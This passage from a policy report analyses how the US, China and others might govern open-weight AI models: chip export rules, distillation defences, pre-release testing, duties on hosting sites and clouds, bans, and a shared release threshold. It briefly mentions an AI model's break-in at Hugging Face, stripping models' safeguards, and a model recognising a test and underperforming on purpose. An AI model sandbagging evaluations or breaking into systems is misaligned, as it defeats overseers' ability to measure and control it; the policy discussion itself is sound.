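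Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is the closest thing to direct evidence that restrictions push users away. But the refusals that prompted it came from American companies' own safeguards, and the case involved only one urgent task. It suggests that a rule requiring models to refuse more security work would drive some defenders to Chinese models, but it is little evidence of how users would respond to a rule requiring tests before release.

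The suspension of Anthropic's two models in June is a poor natural experiment because Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the same month. A rise in the use of Chinese models could have come from the new release as easily as from the suspension.

The effect of a testing rule would probably depend on which American models it covered. A 30-day review would use up little of a closed model's lead, because Chinese open models have trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking. American open models have no such lead. If their release were delayed by a month while Chinese rivals published freely, some developers would probably build on a Chinese model and stay with it. This is conjecture, but it makes the argument in the companies' letter stronger for open models than for closed ones.

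A rule that applied to every model sold in the United States would remove much of the incentive to switch to an untested Chinese model, at least for businesses that obey the law. Customers in other countries could still choose one. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) similarly argues that an outright ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since everyone else would keep access.

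Competition has not stopped China from adding its own controls. In October, two months after the United States exempted open models from review, Chinese ministries proposed licences for first open releases. This suggests that China is not simply copying American permissiveness, although nearly automatic licences would place little burden on its companies.

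## What can governments do about models built abroad?

The American and British governments cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model, and nobody can recall a model once it is published. The two governments can make future models harder to train, regulate domestic companies that host and run published models, and repair their own networks before attackers have better tools. Several measures under discussion in Washington would mainly stop American businesses from using Chinese models. These measures would reduce Chinese companies' market share, but criminals could ignore them.

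*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are a much better target than published weights, which anyone can copy. A developer needs thousands of these chips to train a frontier model, and American companies design most of the best ones.

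### Chips in foreign data centres

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still train models on the same chips by renting them abroad, for example in Malaysia. They could do this because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

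A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The rule applies worldwide, counts linked data centres together, and covers chips already abroad if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

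"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 30 trillion tokens, the training required about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which would take two years on those chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to adapt a model or serve some customers, but hardly enough to train a frontier model in one place.

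The rule may slow Chinese developers considerably. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, from November into 2027. If Moonshot's gap grew to a year, the average wait from a random date to its next major release would rise from three months to six. The extra three months would be valuable to defenders, since open models have trailed closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. But DeepSeek or Alibaba could publish a comparable model in the meantime.

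US chip export controls place much of their burden on other countries. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Commerce Department sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted from there, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Customers with American headquarters are exempt, and Asian data centres have started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) notes that the rule gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, which will make it harder for those buyers to plan.

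Chinese companies could get round the rule in several ways. An exporter has to know who will use the chips, so a customer may hide behind a shell company. To prevent this, the rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers. Smugglers can ignore the rule. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) accuses Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Developers can also use Chinese chips, as Meituan did for its trillion-parameter model, or get more from the chips they have. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large.

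Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes from such efficiency gains that Chinese laboratories are adapting to export controls more than they are being held back by them. The think tank FDD (2025) defends the controls because they delay Chinese developers and raise their costs. Just Security accepts that the controls may delay Chinese developers but doubts that they can still determine who leads in AI. For safety, delaying these developers matters more than who leads.

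Chip controls, however, slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones and do nothing about weights already online. They also encourage Chinese companies to keep releasing open weights, because doing so shifts the cost of running a model to its users, as Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* (2026). The controls may therefore lead to fewer strong Chinese models, with a larger share of them open.

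### Distillation

American developers can also try to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities this way in October. Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning, and isolated its models from one another more strictly.

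These defences seem to have had some effect. One source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* likewise describes the companies as under pressure from both the chip rule and their American rivals.

The US government had done less by mid-October. It had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the practice. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare.

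Measures against distillation affect only developers who depend on American models, and they inconvenience customers who have good reasons to edit a conversation, such as testing their own software. A determined developer could evade them by spreading its requests over many accounts or buying access from an illegal reseller. Their effect on misuse is also indirect. Blocking distillation may make a Chinese model less capable overall, but distillation is a poor way to learn skills that the American model refuses to demonstrate. Much of the anger about distillation is commercial, as the title *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) suggests.

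The US government could go further and cut foreigners off from the best closed models, as it did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that this was hard to sustain while customers could find comparable abilities elsewhere. Zweifel-Keegan cites industry executives who were "unnerved" by the order and feared that it would undercut the government's programme to sell American AI abroad. Such orders also give foreign customers who suddenly lose a closed model an obvious reason to download an open one.

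### Tests and delays before release

Testing models before publication, and delaying those that do badly, would affect everyone who might later download the weights, including criminals. No government measure taken after publication can do that. The drawbacks are that researchers and small companies would wait longer for useful models, as would security teams unless they got early access.

Only China can compel a Chinese developer to delay a release. Other governments can offer incentives, such as access to their markets, or ask for cooperation. Moonshot's K3 was available to British and American testers a few days before its weights came out, and Z.ai chose to hold GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, but either company could refuse next time.

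The United States could more easily impose tests on its own open developers, but export controls would be a clumsy way to do it. Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States. A licensing law might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include protections for speech in case they do.

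### Websites that share models

Hugging Face is an American company, so Congress could regulate it even when a model's developer is out of reach. The law could require it to remove models advertised as stripped of their safeguards, delay the strongest new uploads until someone has tested them, or check the identity of people who download them. Removing the advertised models would be easiest. Identity checks would burden millions of students and programmers to catch a few criminals, so they would make sense only for the most capable models.

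These duties would stop mainly casual users. Developers could upload to a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope instead, and individuals can pass files directly to one another. Removing the attack software ARTEX from GitHub did not stop its spread, as most of its known control panels appeared online afterwards. A delay would work only if the other large sites also applied it, because one early copy is enough for a model to spread.

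Hosting sites can also control only the model itself. Avijit Ghosh, who leads technical AI policy research at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on everything built around the model, including the permissions an AI agent receives. Hugging Face would benefit if regulators focused on something other than models, but the autumn's attacks with ARTEX support Ghosh's point.

### Cloud companies that run the models

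Cloud companies are a more promising place to act. Few people have the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running K3, so most users of the largest models rent access from cloud companies, several of which are in the United States or Europe. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues that policymakers focus too much on chips and too little on the services through which people use AI, such as cloud platforms and identity systems.

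A government could require these companies to identify their large customers, watch for signs of attacks, keep records for investigators and close abusive accounts. This would restore much of the control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. There is already evidence from closed models that this can work. OpenAI's systems flagged and disabled an account that the company linked to the Zhuhai hacker.

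Monitoring by hosts would reduce customers' privacy, and some customers choose open models so that no outsider can read their data. Hosts would also sometimes block legitimate security consultants whose requests look like attacks. A rule could limit the burden by requiring close monitoring only for the most capable models or for customers who run models on a large scale.

An attacker could still rent from a careless host abroad, as the Zhuhai hacker in effect did by using DeepSeek's own service. A criminal group could also run smaller models such as GLM-5.3 on its own machines, and developers keep improving what small models can do. Duties on clouds would therefore work best against the largest models and become less useful as smaller models match their capabilities.

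### Bans and labels by country of origin

Washington had not banned Chinese open models by mid-October, but Zhou describes a narrower approach of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. A procurement ban stops government bodies from buying or using a product. Sound reasons for one include concerns about hidden flaws in a model, political bias in its answers, or dependence on a supplier in a rival country. The ban protects a ministry from those risks, but not from an attacker who uses the same model.

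A ban on all business use would have the same limit and do far more harm. American companies would lose cheap models, and security teams would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used after its break-in. The ban would be unlikely to stop criminals, who already break more serious laws. Industry opposition is also strong. According to the Lawfare article, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models.

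The same article mentions a proposal to make cloud companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would probably work as a ban, because the easiest way for a host to avoid liability would be to drop the models. Requiring hosts to monitor every powerful model, wherever it came from, would instead give them a reason to catch attackers.

A gentler option is to label products that contain Chinese models, which buyers such as hospitals and banks may want to know about. But someone would have to decide which models count as Chinese, and that is hard when developers have made more than 170,000 new versions of Qwen and most large American open releases are adapted from Chinese models. Buyers also couldn't tell from a label whether the model is good at hacking.

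*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks whether a government could enforce a ban on open-weight models. A government could probably enforce one against large companies, which have auditors and contracts, but not against a person with a copy on a private machine. The measures therefore differ greatly in whom they affect.

| Measure | When it acts | Effect on a criminal | Effect on Chinese companies' business |
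|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Before training | Stronger models arrive later | Large |
| Action against distillation | During training | Possibly the same, but smaller | Moderate |
| Tests or delays | Before release | Dangerous models arrive later or not at all | Small if rivals face the same rule |
| Duties on hosting sites | At and after release | Deters casual users | Small |
| Duties on cloud companies | After release | Makes rented models riskier to misuse | Small if the duties cover all models |
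| Business or procurement bans | After release | Almost none | Large for a business ban |
| Labels of origin | After release | None | Uncertain |
| Stronger defences | Before and after release | Fewer attacks succeed | None |

### Using the delay to prepare

Better defences are the only measure in the table that needs no cooperation from China and works whichever model an attacker uses. Governments can give hospitals, utilities and software makers early access to the best closed models, pay for repairs, and replace equipment that nobody can repair. This spending would still be useful if open models turned out to be less dangerous than expected, because the repairs also protect against ordinary hackers.

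But many organisations are slow to install security updates, and a few months' warning helps much less against biological weapons than against hacking. In British tests, good security still kept Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the best-defended simulated network, but it may not work as well against the open models of 2027.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the three-day summit in Washington produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*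 (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's remark that it must develop under human control.

By mid-November, the United States and China planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

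Two days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, on the day the American chip rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Neither government appears to have published results from the November talks on AI by early December, so it is unclear whether the talks produced any.

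An incident channel is suited to accidents with closed models, such as the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face, because the developer can still shut the model down. Once a model's weights are published, a warning can only help other people prepare. The exchange on testing could do more for open models if it led both countries to run the same tests before release. Wang Ruomeng, the Chinese planning official who announced faster work on an AI law, has also called for countries to coordinate how they disclose vulnerabilities, 凤凰网 reports. If countries did this, Chinese developers could report the software flaws that a new model finds before they publish its weights.

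France has tried a broader agreement. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to have outside testing done "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the governments that matter most for open models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

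### What a shared release threshold would need

A useful agreement would set a level of danger above which developers must delay publishing a model's weights or not publish them at all. That level would have to be based on direct tests of dangerous abilities, because K3 was probably below California's compute threshold and general rankings are a poor guide to a model's hacking ability.

For hacking, the threshold could be a success rate on a simulated network. Suppose governments decided that no open model should take over a defended network in more than 5% of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail 59 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05), so 59 straight failures would be fairly strong evidence that a model was below the limit. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost $42 in AISI's tests, and at that price 59 runs would cost about $2,500. AISI made only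 ten attempts on some simulated networks, which is too few for a rule that could block a release.

Testers would also have to remove the model's refusals, give it good tools and retrain it for attacks, since criminals can do the same. The limit would need a margin for improvements not yet discovered. Testing for biological risks would be harder, because testers cannot safely or cheaply run the full process of making a weapon, and governments would hesitate to share detailed questions about it.

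A Chinese company is unlikely to give unreleased weights to an American agency for testing, and OpenAI is just as unlikely to give its own to a Chinese agency. It would be more realistic for each country's institute to run the same tests on its own developers' models and share the results.

Checking compliance is easier for open models than for closed ones. Before release, the developer could give the other government a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After release, anyone could recompute the code to confirm that the published model is the one that passed the tests. The other government could also repeat the tests on the public file, so a developer that had lied about the results would risk exposure within weeks.

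But by then the dangerous model would already be public, so the agreement would need a penalty large enough to deter cheating, such as barring the developer's later models from foreign clouds and markets. Testers might also miss an ability because the model recognised the test and performed badly on purpose. A developer in a third country could also publish a comparable model without joining the agreement.

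China might find such an agreement easier to carry out than the United States would. Its ministries have already proposed licences for first open releases and could make a test a condition of getting one. American officials have exempted open models from a voluntary review. To require a test, Congress would have to pass a law that could survive a free-speech challenge.
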